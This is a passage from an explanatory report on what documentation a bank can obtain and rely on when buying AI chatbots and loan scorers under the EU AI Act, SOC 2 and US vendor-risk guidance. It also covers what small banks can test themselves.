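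The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns these duties into a Model Documentation Form. The form marks each item as intended for the EU's AI Office, for national authorities or for companies that build on the model. Details of energy use, for example, go only to the authorities. Developers that sign this part of the Code also promise to answer further necessary questions from companies that build on their models, normally within 14 days. The software company can use that promise, but the bank can use it only if it builds on the model itself. Otherwise, the bank should ask the software company to put its questions to the developer.

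The duties in Article 53 have applied since 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems with the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts and toys. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. A bank that buys a loan scorer in 2027 should therefore require the Article 13 information by contract instead of waiting for the law to do so.

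### Why a SOC 2 report gives no presumption of conformity

If a high-risk system has a presumption of conformity, authorities must assume that it meets a legal requirement unless there is evidence that it does not. A provider mainly gets this presumption by following a harmonised standard, which a European standards body writes at the European Commission's request. The Commission must also have published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers. Delays in writing these standards were one reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

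Where standards are missing or inadequate, the Commission can adopt its own specifications, which can also support a presumption of conformity. A certificate under an EU cybersecurity scheme can support that presumption only for the Act's cybersecurity requirements.

A SOC 2 report doesn't create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because its criteria come from an American accountants' institute and are not a harmonised standard. A model card doesn't either, because it has no fixed criteria. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, would create one only if the EU adopted it for this purpose. Signing the Code of Practice doesn't create one, though a developer may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. A vendor can still use any of these as evidence, but the authorities could find it insufficient. For example, the auditor's tests of access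 controls in a SOC 2 report could support the security part of the vendor's technical documentation.

A buyer can also read too much into the CE marking, which indicates that a product meets EU requirements. For a credit scorer, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, signs the declaration and applies the marking, and no outside body has to test the system. This process is very similar to the supplier's declaration on which Arnold and colleagues modelled IBM's FactSheets, with the addition of fines for providers that break the rules.

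### The bank's chatbot after all the papers arrive

Even if the bank has received everything it could ask for by 2028, the AI Act will have added little for the version that only answers questions about accounts and fees. That use is not on the high-risk list, so the software company owes the bank no instructions under Article 13. The software company must make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI, and it is the one that receives the developer's information. The bank will have a SOC 2 report, a system card and whatever its contract requires.

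The loan scorer is high-risk because it assesses people's creditworthiness, and the bank now also has the instructions for use. The table shows what the bank would still have to find out.

| What the bank needs to know | Best document it holds | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Does the chatbot quote the right fees in each country? | The vendor's datasheet | Answers marked against the bank's own price lists |
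| Do the scores predict default among its applicants? | Instructions for use | Results on its own past loans |
| Why did this applicant get a low score? | Instructions on interpreting the output | A reason that staff can check and tell the applicant |
| Is it still the model the vendor tested? | SOC 2 report, if it covers model changes | Notice of changes, and a repeat test |
| Can an agent reach accounts it shouldn't? | System card and SOC 2 report | A test of the permissions the bank has set |

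The third row is the most awkward legally. US lending law gives rejected applicants a right to the specific reasons for the rejection, and the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that seriously affect them. The bank has to provide both. A language model will readily write a plausible reason for a score, but that reason may not be what produced it. The bank could test this by changing only the stated factor, such as the applicant's existing debt, and checking whether the score changes.

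The bank also keeps some duties of its own. It must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the scorer, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the system. EU banks can meet their duty to monitor the scorer by following the internal governance rules they already have under financial law. Before the first use, the bank must also assess how the scorer could affect people's fundamental rights. In similar cases it may rely on an assessment the provider has already made, which is the clearest permission in either regime to use a vendor's document in place of new work, but it must update anything out of date.

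The bank can also take on the software company's duties by accident. If it puts its own name on a high-risk chatbot, it becomes the provider unless a contract allocates the duties differently. It also becomes the provider if it buys the plain fee chatbot and writes a prompt that makes the chatbot score applicants. The bank would then be responsible to the authorities for the full technical documentation of a product whose inner workings it has never seen. The original provider would normally have to help, but not if it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Such a statement in the datasheet could therefore harm the bank far more than a missing accuracy figure.

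### Whether small buyers can do these checks

Many banks are much smaller than this one and object that they cannot do what regulators expect. The American Fintech Council (2026) warned that banks may have little bargaining power with large cloud providers and AI developers, and may see little of what those companies do. The OCC (2025) asked community banks about trouble with contracts, due diligence and oversight of their main technology vendors. *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (Campbell, 2026) reports regulators' own complaints that these vendors, which run banks' account systems, sometimes tell banks little and can disrupt due diligence.

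The objection is stronger for some checks than for others. A bank with ten branches can write 200 questions about its own fees in an afternoon or two, and its staff know the answers better than any auditor would. It can also refuse to let the chatbot handle loans. But it can't inspect a developer's training data, and it may not have enough cases to test a loan scorer. If it made 300 loans and 15 borrowers defaulted, a scorer that caught 9 of them would again have a rate of 60%, but with a margin of error of about 25 percentage points either way, which more diligence or expertise wouldn't reduce.

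It would help if banks shared the work of assessing vendors, and the FDIC has been considering an industry body that would write common standards and certify vendors. *Banking Innovation Standards Development Organization* (2026) proposes an assessment that many banks could reuse and the body would update over time. The law firm Clark Hill adds that the body would monitor certified vendors and that community banks stand to benefit most. A shared assessment seems well suited to questions with the same answer for every customer, such as whether a vendor encrypts stored messages or how it approves a new model.

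A certificate would be less useful for the loan scorer unless the banks also pooled their results. Twenty banks of that size would have about 300 defaults between them, which would cut the margin of error to around 6 points. The pooled rate would at least show whether the product works at all, though it could still be wrong for any one bank, just as the sepsis model's results varied between nine hospitals in a single network.

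The proposed US guidance would also let a bank accept a risk that it lacks the bargaining power to remove, if that fits the amount of risk the bank has chosen to take, according to National Law Review's *Proposed Interagency Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). Accepting the risk is realistic for a bank that can't operate without its account system and has few vendors to choose from. It is much harder to justify for an optional loan scorer, because much of the risk falls on applicants who never agreed to it.

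Regulators could also press vendors directly. In a statement issued with the proposal, they said they would consider transparency when deciding how often to examine the companies that run community banks' account systems. Those companies may find the FDIC harder to ignore than one small bank. The statement does not cover AI developers as such, so a small bank that wants to know more about the model behind its chatbot still has to ask the software company.
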